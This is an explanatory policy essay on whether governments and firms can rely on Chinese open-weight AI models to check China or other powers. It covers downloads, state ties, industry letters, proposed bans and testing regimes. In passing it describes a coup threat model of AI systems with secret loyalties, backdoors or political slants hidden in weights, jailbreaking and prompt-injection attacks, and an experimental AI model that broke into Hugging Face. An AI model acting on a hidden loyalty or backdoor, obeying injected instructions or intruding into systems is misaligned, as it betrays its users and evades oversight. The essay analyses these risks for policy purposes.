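# Relying on a rival's open AI models to check that same rival

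## What it means to check a power with models that power supplies

An open-weight model is an AI model that its maker has published for download, so anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. Many governments, companies and researchers value such models both as cheap tools and as a political safeguard, because no single company or state has sole control of capable AI when many people have copies of it. During 2025 and 2026, Chinese companies became the leading suppliers. A government that wants a strong open model as protection against Chinese power in AI is therefore likely to find that many of the best candidates come from companies under the Chinese state's authority. Whether such a model can protect it depends a good deal on what the download contains and what kind of protection the government wants.

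### What the download contains

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a design, called the architecture, that determines how a computer combines them. To write text, the computer uses the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far, picks a token, and repeats the process. The maker sets the weights by training the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting them little by little until its predictions improve, then training it further on chosen examples of how to answer and what to decline. The finished file is shaped by all that text but contains no record of it, and nobody can recover a full record from the weights.

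*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University policy brief, compares four of the main Chinese model families as of December 2025. The makers released the weights, architecture and code for each, and published a technical report within three weeks of launch, but they did not release the training data. According to a Nikkei Asia report that KrASIA republished in August 2026, the training data is also unreleased for every Chinese model at the centre of the current American debate. Without the data, an outsider cannot tell what the maker filtered out of it, or repeat the training to check whether the technical report describes it correctly.

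An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with its training data and training code. Few makers release both. The American research institute Ai2 (2026) publishes its training data, and the size of that material helps explain why this is unusual. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, has roughly tripled Ai2's storage there to nearly two petabytes. The press often calls models "open source" whether or not their training data and code are released, which hides the difference that matters most to anyone who distrusts the maker.

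The holder of an open-weight file can still do a great deal with it. The licences on Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 allow anyone to use, modify and redistribute them. The holder can disconnect the machine from the internet, fine-tune the model on private documents, compress it to fit smaller hardware or strip out its refusals. The maker cannot stop any of this or see what users type. Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nikkei Asia that a user who runs a Chinese model on their own infrastructure has "full control over the model". This is true of where the data goes but overstates the user's control over the model's behaviour. Holders control what happens to the weights once they have them, but they had no say in what the maker trained into the weights and cannot see it.

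Downloading a model frees its holder from needing the maker's consent, but this independence has two practical limits. First, many people never download the model. They use the maker's own app or its API (a paid connection to the maker's servers), and then, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, their data is typically under that company's control and may be sent to China. Second, large models need a lot of hardware. The smallest Qwen3 model has 0.6 billion weights and needs very little, but Kimi-K2 has a trillion, so a holder without data-centre equipment must rent it and may then need a cloud company's consent.

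### Why open weights look like a safeguard

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, sets out the worry about concentrated power in detail. It considers AI systems far more capable than any that existed when it was published, ones that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking. The report argues that a very small group could use such systems to seize a state, even an established democracy, and it names three dangers.

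One danger is a workforce of AI systems loyal to a few leaders. Even dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A leader who replaces them with machines that obey only him no longer needs anyone's cooperation. A second danger is secret loyalty, where someone builds a system that passes its tests and appears to follow the law while secretly serving a particular person or group. If that system helps design its successors, the loyalty can spread to them. A third is exclusive access, where a handful of executives or officials have capabilities that nobody else can match or even properly assess.

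Forethought therefore recommends that AI companies share capabilities with several independent parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. It calls a sole provider a single point of failure, because one hidden loyalty or security flaw would then be in every system the government and the army use. Several developers of similar ability could also set their systems to monitor each other. Forethought accepts that publishing everything would do most to prevent exclusive access, but it would share some capabilities, such as those for military research, only with trusted outsiders like auditors and safety institutes. It thinks most other capabilities can be made public with negligible risk.

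Open weights are an obvious way to follow that advice, but they address some of the dangers better than others. They help most against exclusive access, because a maker no longer has sole control of a model once it publishes the weights, though it may keep a better model back. They do very little against loyal machine workforces, since a would-be autocrat can fine-tune an open model for obedience like anyone else. Their effect on secret loyalties is mixed. Outsiders can examine the weights, which they cannot do with a closed model, but Forethought wants auditors to have the training data too, and ideally the training code and logs, which makers of open-weight models tend to withhold.

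A ministry that runs Qwen in one department and DeepSeek in another still has one supplier if the other goes bankrupt or makes a bad model. But the two suppliers are not fully independent, because both answer to the Chinese government. Using both gives the ministry hardly any extra protection against a decision in Beijing.

### Counterweight, inspector, fallback

People who say that open models "check" a powerful actor can mean different things, and a model that is good for one kind of check may be useless for another.

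A **counterweight** works because others have capability comparable to the rival's, so the rival cannot get its way simply by being the only one with that capability. For example, Singapore's national AI programme decided to build its flagship language model on Qwen3, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Whatever its motives, Singapore gets a capable model of its own without training one from scratch.

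An **inspector** is a model used to examine the rival's claims, code or operations. Hall describes the best-known instance in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

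A **fallback** is a service that the rival cannot cut off. Pierre Baque, whose company sells design software to manufacturers, told Nikkei Asia that many of them in Europe and the United States use Chinese open-weight models because they do not trust Anthropic or OpenAI with critical data. Their stated reason is secrecy, but a manufacturer that runs the model on its own servers can also keep working if an American vendor cuts off its account.

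These uses have quite different requirements. A counterweight has to keep up with the rival's best models, which is a problem because evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, as Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. A fallback only has to be good enough for the job, and a two-year-old model may be good enough to sort invoices. An inspector doesn't have to be the strongest model available, but its user must be able to rely on it for the subject being inspected, since a political slant that doesn't affect spreadsheet work could ruin a report on Chinese procurement.

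In the Hugging Face and manufacturing cases, the model is Chinese and the power being checked is American. These are the easier cases, because the model's maker has no evident reason to protect the party being examined. Using Chinese models to check China is harder, because the maker, or the state with authority over it, is also the rival. Examples include a defence ministry that counts a copy of Kimi among its own capabilities in a contest with Beijing, a newspaper that uses Qwen to read Chinese customs records, and a hospital that keeps DeepSeek on its own machines in case Chinese online services become unavailable.

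### Who supplies the models

Five Chinese makers come up throughout this debate. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and startled investors worldwide with its R1 model in January 2025. Alibaba, the listed retail and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen family. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes GLM. MiniMax mostly kept its models closed until 2025, when it turned to open releases. These five are the best known, but Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly.

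In the United States, Google offers Gemma, and OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. The main European developer is the French company Mistral. Meinhardt and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese developers ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between rival answers. The only other non-Chinese entry in the top 25 was a Mistral model. They warn that such votes are easy to game, but so large a margin is hard to explain by gaming alone.

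American companies have since put more into open releases. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, and Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights. An Amazon executive said customers had been asking for American open models, partly because they were unsure of continued access to foreign ones (Anews, *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip*, 2026). Two days later, the chip company Nvidia announced the next generation of its Nemotron family (Martindale, *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*, 2026). These releases are too recent to show up in most adoption figures.

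Nobody has a full count of who uses which models, because copies on private servers send no usage data. There are only partial counts. Hugging Face (2026) published the Chinese share of downloads from its site, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* adds the American share and the exact period. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives the shares for popular new models, taken from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study by Longpre and colleagues (2025). UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* reports figures from a tracker of OpenRouter, an American service through which developers send requests to many different models. The Korea Times' *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (2026) covers which models Korean developers build on.

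| Measure | Period | Chinese | American | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Downloads from Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | Hugging Face; daily.dev |
| Downloads of popular new models | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% | The Decoder |
| Base of new Korean models | January to August 2026 | 49.3% | 35.9% | The Korea Times |
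| Tokens on OpenRouter | Latest week as of 3 December 2026 | 73% | 19% | UA.News |

Chinese models lead in every row, which seems secure, but the size of the lead is less certain. The two rows for Hugging Face downloads overlap by half a year, yet China and the United States together make up a third of the total in one and more than three quarters in the other, so the two counts must use different denominators. Models from individual users with no clear home country account for about half of all downloads on the site, which may explain some of the difference. The figure of 41% for China's share of the world's open AI therefore reflects only one method of counting. The OpenRouter figures cover closed models as well as open ones.

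Raw download totals deserve even more caution. Automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, as Hugging Face acknowledges, and Longpre and colleagues removed duplicates for that reason. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, beside Hugging Face figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) track about 1,500 mainline models and find that China overtook the United States in the summer of 2025 and had a cumulative lead of a little over 400 million downloads by March 2026.

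What people build with a model is better evidence of reliance than download counts. According to figures that Constellation Research quotes, Hugging Face held 151,448 derivatives of Qwen by the summer of 2026, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among scientific papers that used a single, open-weight model family, half used Qwen and 60.5% used some Chinese model. American businesses use these models too. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites a congressional report according to which 60% of token requests from the United States on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

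The lead does not extend to the general public. American models had 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter of 2026, according to an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported by UA.News. Chinese models are strongest among developers, whose users may never learn which model a product runs on. Adoption is uneven even among developers. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found at the start of 2026 that Qwen and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek accounted for most of it, while Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot had relatively little.

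### What "state-linked" covers

American officials and commentators often describe these makers as linked to the Chinese state. The phrase covers several kinds of ties, and not every company has all of them.

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges all Chinese AI companies, whoever owns them, to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, as it does other organisations and citizens. The law allows the state to demand help, but it isn't evidence that the state has demanded anything of a particular AI company. The state regulates content more openly, through 2023 rules that require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Meinhardt and colleagues expect such restrictions, along with the duty to register models, to shape a developer's work from the collection of training data through to fine-tuning. Some influence of this kind is close to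 certain for a model that its maker also wants to offer legally in China, even if the government never contacts the company directly to ask for changes.

State investment is much patchier. Z.ai, which began at Tsinghua University, counts state entities among its funders, along with Alibaba and Tencent. Those two companies also back Moonshot. DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, and the Stanford brief found that it succeeded with limited direct state support, if any. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium only after the company's V3 model had become well known. The attention appears to have brought constraints, since some DeepSeek executives were later reported to be under travel restrictions.

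Subsidised computing falls in between. The state has supported building data centres that AI developers could use, and some local governments now offer money and favourable policies to organisations that work with open-source communities. But according to the brief, support for open-weight models has mostly consisted of favourable conditions for the whole field, including decades of investment in engineering education, and has seldom included direct subsidies to the models' makers.

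In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, to its Entity List, saying the company had helped modernise China's military. American exporters need a licence to supply a company on that list. The listing does not forbid anyone to download GLM, and it reflects the judgement of the American government, which is itself a party to the contest.

Sources differ on how much of China's lead in open models is the state's doing. The congressional report that Uren describes refers to a "deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". In *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) writes that China has gone "all in" on open source. In a Stanford study, Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that state support has played a substantial role but is "not the sole determinant" of success. They also point to researchers who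 want standing in their field, companies that hope free models will bring paying customers, and competition that pushed even Baidu, long an advocate of closed models, into open releases. Their account fits the history of DeepSeek better, and it is consistent with the government having seen what companies were doing and made it a strategy. For someone who plans to rely on these models, the origin of the policy matters less than the state's current power over the companies that make them. The intelligence law gives it that power even over companies it never funded.

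### The same question about American models

The same problem can arise with any supplier of models, not only China. Forethought names the United States as the country then at the frontier of AI and China as a possible successor, and the people it fears most are heads of state and the leaders of frontier AI companies. About 36% of new Korean models build on American bases, 49% on Chinese ones and only 15% on Korean ones, so a Korean check on either great power would mostly rely on foreign weights. Amazon's Ergo is free to download, subject to Amazon's acceptable use policy. If a European competition authority used Ergo to examine Amazon's cloud contracts, it would have to ask how training had shaped the model's output about Amazon, and whether Amazon would publish a successor once the findings came out. The authority might well trust American courts and newspapers to expose a rigged model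 sooner than Chinese ones would, which would be a reason to think the risk smaller, but it would still have to check for rigging.

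## The case for relying on a rival's open models

Defenders of Chinese open-weight models usually answer the fear of a rigged model by pointing to what changes once the file is on the user's own machine. Many made this case in response to events in July 2026, when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable American models. American officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, which Moonshot denies, and suggested several ways to restrict Chinese models.

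### What possession gives the holder

A file of weights cannot open a network connection by itself, because it does nothing until the holder runs it with a separate program of their choice. Connecting the model to email or a web browser gives its output a route to the outside world, and some file formats can carry executable code along with the weights. But the holder, not the maker, controls both of these things.

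The maker also cannot take back a model that someone has downloaded. Sequoia Capital, an American investment firm that worries about Western dependence on Chinese releases, accepts that a company can run, modify and keep using its downloaded copy without anyone's permission. Nor can the maker see who is running it, which makes users hard to count but helps those who want to keep their use private. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once Moonshot released the weights later that month, other companies could host the model.

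A ministry that downloads an open model can test it in March and still be using the same weights in September, because the maker cannot alter the ministry's copy. A customer of a closed service has to trust the vendor not to change the model. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected.

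Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model, and developers have already published versions of Chinese models that answer questions the originals declined. Because the weights are free to download, many outsiders can examine them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) contrasts this with closed models, whose inner workings only the company's own staff can see. Brookings also says that people who want restrictions on Chinese models cite national security threats with little or no evidence. Indeed, nobody has publicly proved a deliberate backdoor in a leading Chinese release.

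If all of this is right, a model's origin matters less than who runs the server. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model, Semafor reports. Her point matters most for the largest models. Even at half a byte per weight, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so most of its users will rent the hardware. A hospital that sends patient records to Moonshot's own service shares them with Moonshot, but it could run identical weights at a European cloud company without Moonshot receiving anything.

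### The letters of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter defending open weights. It had roughly 25 signers at first, according to Fortune (2026). A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270, including Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and foreign companies such as Siemens, SAP, Nokia and Lenovo.

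The signatories argue that open weights let small organisations build on advanced models without paying for the best closed model every time, and that customers who hold the weights are not locked into one provider. They say that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", the same phrase Forethought used about sole suppliers. They concede that nobody can recall weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace, but answer that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They ask governments to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

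The letter is about American leadership and never mentions China, so a company could agree with all of it and still hope that Washington would ban Kimi. Arcee AI, for example, signed the letter and sells what its *Building Open Intelligence* calls "open models from an American research lab". A law against all open weights would hurt Arcee, but a law that removed only its Chinese competitors might help it. Its signature is therefore evidence only of its view on the broader law.

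Other signatories also have interests at stake. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, while Anthropic stayed out, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether the support was genuine. There is some reason to ask, since OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape". Yoav Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that Nvidia benefits when many companies train models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, adds that academics benefit too, himself included. These interests make the list of signatories less impressive, but they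 don't affect whether a downloaded model file can send data back to its developer.

A different letter does defend access to Chinese models. The Little Tech Association, a new group of American startups, addressed it to President Trump and two senior officials. Its signatories, who numbered 179 according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*, included the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that they asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. Just Security conflates the two letters, which makes the big companies look more committed to Chinese models than their own letter shows.

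### Who gains if Chinese weights disappear

The startups mainly argued that losing access to Chinese models would hurt competition. Suhail Doshi, the founder of one of them, said that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" without them, and that the survivors would have to pay Anthropic. The association warned in its letter that a ban would "entrench incumbents". Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) likewise said a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. A White House official called the reports of a ban baseless speculation.

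The argument concerns the concentration of power as well as startups' costs. If the most capable open models are Chinese, removing them pushes everyone who needs that level of capability towards a few closed American services. A policy meant to limit Beijing's influence would then increase the power of two or three companies in California. Brookings calls this an "overconcentration of power" and fears that the winners would shape the rules against new entrants. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* objects to companies that ask the government to shut the global open-source ecosystem out of the American market and then call the result competition.

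In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user. With a closed model, he says, a company lets people use the AI for the time being, under guidelines that it can tighten. He thinks that if AI becomes as important as many expect, the difference could be one of "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs".

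How strongly this argument supports using Chinese weights in particular depends on what other open models are available. Neither Meta's Muse Glimmer nor Amazon's Ergo had come out when the startups wrote their letter. Every good open model from another country weakens the claim that a ban would leave users with only closed services, though they would still have fewer suppliers and probably higher prices. Neither Brookings nor Konwinski treats Chinese supply as a permanent answer. Brookings wants American companies to build open models as good as the best Chinese ones, and Konwinski wants a publicly supported research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier. Open models also need funding. Artzi notes that open-source software relies largely on donated labour, while training a model takes expensive hardware and energy. He adds that if Chinese makers did rely on distillation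 from closed American models, they benefited partly from the closed companies' spending, and the supply of open models would be less independent of those companies than it looks.

Alexander himself doubts that open weights will last. Because owners can retrain an open model, a criminal can retrain one to hack, whatever safeguards the maker put in. He expects governments to do little until open models cause conspicuous harm, then panic and ban them. An opinion column in Semafor argues that enforcing a ban on Chinese models would be futile, and that governments should prepare for a world in which powerful models are free to download. Both predictions could be right. A ban would probably not remove the files from private hard disks, but law-abiding institutions such as hospitals and ministries would have to stop using their copies, even though the maker cannot recall the model.

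### Countries that fear someone else

A government outside the United States and China may worry mainly that Washington or an American company will one day cut off its access to AI or change the terms. For that government, a Chinese open-weight model is a check on someone other than the model's maker. Moonshot has no evident reason to sabotage a model that makes Brazil or Indonesia less dependent on OpenAI, and the Chinese government may even want that result. The Next Web notes that Xi Jinping has been promoting cheap, open AI to the rest of the world. A government that distrusts Beijing's motives can still use the model, as long as its interests and Beijing's align on this question.

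Singapore's choice of Qwen3 for its national model fits this reasoning, as does some European manufacturers' preference for Chinese weights over American services. Public statements of the argument tend to be more general. Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), an open letter from largely European groups including Wikimedia Deutschland and the French laboratory Kyutai, presents open-source AI as a way for Europe to gain digital sovereignty. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips a sovereign buyer would need, wrote in July 2026 that open models "enable sovereignty". Both arguments would support a French or American open model as well as a Chinese one.

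The main reply comes from Chinmayi Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), which compares the free models to the telecoms equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold around the world. It argues that China gives away the weights in order to sell the products around them and control the dependency that results. This objection applies best to a country that downloads Qwen and then rents Alibaba's cloud to run it, and much less to one that runs the model on its own machines. The third-country argument is also limited, because many governments have disputes with China as well as worries about America. When India uses a Chinese model to reduce its dependence on American companies, the model's maker has no stake in the outcome, but it does have one when Indian officials ask the same model to summarise reports from India's disputed border with China.

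### Freedom from the servers and freedom from the training

Sacks's argument can reassure companies that are, in her words, "worried about data being sent to China", but it does not settle what the maker trained into the model.

A newspaper that uses Qwen to read Chinese customs records can run the model offline, which keeps its sources safe from Alibaba. But if training has taught the model to pass over certain regions or companies, its summaries will still leave them out, and no one could detect the omission from the network logs. Retraining might fix the problem, but the newspaper would first have to discover it.

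The hope that outsiders will find such faults rests on a comparison with open-source software, which the signatories of the industry letter draw explicitly. The comparison is weaker than it seems because nobody can read trillions of weights the way a programmer reads source code, seeing what each line does. Outsiders mostly have to try inputs and observe the outputs instead. The programmer Simon Willison argues that, without the training data, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model would insert backdoors into the code it writes. He adds that Qwen 3 certainly has built-in opinions about Taiwan.

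Brookings describes open-weight models as vital for users who want to adapt a model but "would gain little additional benefit" from knowing how its maker produced the weights. That may be true of a startup building a customer-service tool, but anyone using a model to check the rival that made it has good reason to want to know what went into the training.

Just Security's proposal has a similar gap. It would admit Chinese and American models to the market on equal terms once they passed tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. Those tests might show that K3 is safe to sell, but none is designed to find a political slant or a hidden loyalty, the faults that would matter to the newspaper.

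### What would have to be true

The case for relying on a rival's models therefore rests on several claims of fact, and different uses need different ones.

- The holder, or a host the maker cannot influence, really does run the model, and the software and connections around it give the maker no way in. Every use needs this, and a competent holder can largely arrange it.
- The copy stays good enough for the job and legal to use for as long as the holder needs it. For a fallback that sorts invoices this may be easy. A counterweight has to keep up with a moving rival, and Alexander puts the best open models about six months behind the closed frontier.
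- Without Chinese weights, users would have no adequate open model from anywhere else. The concentration argument depends on this, and each new American or European release makes it less true.
- Retraining can remove the maker's slant as well as the refusals that are easy to notice, without spoiling the model's other abilities.
- The weights contain no backdoor, or outsiders would find one before it did damage.
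- The model works as well on questions about its maker and its maker's government as it does on other subjects. A manufacturer designing pumps can do without this one, but an inspector of Chinese power can't.

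## The case for excluding, limiting or replacing them

Americans who worry about Chinese open-weight models disagree about what to do. Some want the government to keep the models out of sensitive systems whatever tests show. Others would admit any model that passes a published test. Still others think the only lasting remedy is to build American open models that people prefer. Most hold more than one of these views. The fullest official case for exclusion, a joint report by two U.S. House committees, also recommends systematic testing and an American alternative.

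### Keeping them out

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published their report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. In the foreword, the committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but carriers, mostly small rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

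The chairmen expect AI to be harder to remove than radio equipment, which technicians can find on masts. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside a product whose buyers never learn where the model came from.

The committees made five findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, though much of that use is hard to track.
- Companies choose them for their low cost, freedom to customise and near-frontier performance, and no American open model competes on price and performance.
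- Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply training data.
- China distributes open weights as a deliberate strategy to make others dependent, and has begun to make money from that dependence.
- The risks are growing as the models improve, and their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

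The comparison with Huawei is strongest on tracing and weaker on the difficulty of removal. The chairmen themselves say that replacing a model can take months of work, far less than the years and $5 billion associated with removing Huawei's equipment. Unlike a phone network, a downloaded model also doesn't need its maker to maintain it.

Most of the findings concern market share, alleged theft and dependence. Only the warning about ordinary evaluations concerns hidden faults in a downloaded model, and Uren, writing in Lawfare, calls that part "a bit handwavy". He points out that any AI system may have security risks that are hard to detect, so organisations should plan for them wherever the model comes from. DoorDash, one of the companies the committees questioned, said it treats a model's outputs as untrusted and checks the model's files against cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints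 that change if anyone alters a file. That check would catch later tampering, but not anything the maker put in before release.

Uren is right that the committees describe something possible that they have not found. American officials were already probing Chinese models for backdoors by July 2026, according to *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026), but no proof has become public. The argument for exclusion can still hold because it is precautionary. If ordinary tests cannot tell a clean model from a doctored one, a buyer has to go by who made it and who can give the maker orders. That gives a defence ministry whose adversary is Beijing a strong reason to exclude Chinese models, but it is a fairly weak reason for a food delivery company to do so.

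The chairmen also cite a September 2026 advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that the agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. If the accusation is true, it bears on how these companies acquired their capabilities, but it doesn't show that any of them put backdoors in the weights it published or sabotaged them in other ways.

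The foreword's most alarming examples concern hacking. An American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to public reports, the hackers who broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. These dangers exist because anyone can download the weights, and barring an American ministry from using GLM would not stop criminals from doing so.

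The committees' proposed bans are narrower than the foreword might suggest. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the proposals would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop anyone from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. A hotel chain, for example, could still use Qwen to answer guests. In a July letter to DoorDash, which the House Homeland Security Committee released, the chairmen had accepted that companies use these models partly to avoid relying on a few proprietary providers.

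### The DeepSeek order

The committees wanted to build on the government's existing ban on one maker, DeepSeek. Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 requires civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove existing ones from their systems. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, signed it on 24 July 2026 under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, but the department did not make it public until 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Agencies can ask for exceptions, for example to protect mission-critical work, and the secretary must review the order every year. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes.

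The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Because of this extension, the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), describes the civilian restrictions as broader than the separate DeepSeek orders from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence. Many civilian contractors must now make a reasonable inquiry into what they and their subcontractors use, and report any covered product within three business days of identifying it, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Identifying covered products may not be simple, because DeepSeek has published small models that it made by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs, and a contractor might have to decide whether a modified Llama counts.

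Mullin's reasons apply much more to DeepSeek's hosted service than to its weights. He objected that the company stores data in China, collects personal information when users open accounts, and receives whatever officials type. He also warned that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the research he cited concerned DeepSeek's iPhone app. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of his privacy concerns could apply to American models too. His objections are a good reason to block the app but a poor reason to remove a third-party tool that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server and never contacts China. A blanket rule does, however, spare each agency from checking how every tool is connected.

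### Objections to a wider ban

A ban that covered private users would raise harder problems. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how it would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or to one that an American startup had improved. Kyle Chan of Brookings told CNBC that an outright ban could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech because the models are freely available online (Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*). He suggested that the government use procurement rules to discourage its suppliers from using the models, and publish its findings about the models' security.

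Brookings also objects that bans invite retaliation and reduce the incentive to innovate, presumably because American companies would no longer have to match cheap Chinese rivals. The risk of retaliation is real. Beijing vowed to respond to threatened American sanctions on its AI companies, according to Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, and the House chairmen say it has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. A ban confined to federal systems might still provoke retaliation, but it leaves most of the market open to competition and largely avoids the free-speech objection, since the government is choosing its own tools.

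### Admitting what passes a test

In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official who led its AI diplomacy argues that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allies. The official wants a standard that any model could pass, whether open or closed, American or foreign. It would measure several things:

- how easily a user can talk the model out of its safeguards, known as jailbreaking;
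- how easily an attacker can take control of it by hiding instructions in a web page or document that it reads, known as prompt injection or, when the model is acting on a user's behalf, agent hijacking;
- whether it contains backdoors;
- how far its answers follow the political line of a foreign adversary.

The official says that all of these are measurable and that no Chinese model would come close to passing. The claim is easy to believe for jailbreaks, because testers can try the same attacks on every model and count how often each one works. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this, DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for comparable American models. Testers can also score answers to political questions. Backdoors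 are harder to measure, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never set one off. Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser now at the American Enterprise Institute, accepts that no certificate can guarantee that even a mid-sized model has no backdoors.

Jailbreak scores are also a doubtful guide to whether a model is suitable for checking its maker. An American open model might pass a jailbreak test, then circulate within days in a retrained version without its refusals. An investigator may even want fewer refusals, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. Resistance to hidden instructions, however, matters to almost any user, because an attacker could use such instructions to make a ministry's own system act against it.

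The main tester would be CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The former official estimates that regular evaluations would cost $60 million a year. Besides funding, slow decisions are an obstacle. The official recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. A joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 went much faster. The official wants close allies to conduct such assessments routinely, which would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss the results as protectionism. Joint assessments might also reassure a third country that trusts neither Washington nor Beijing to judge the other's models.

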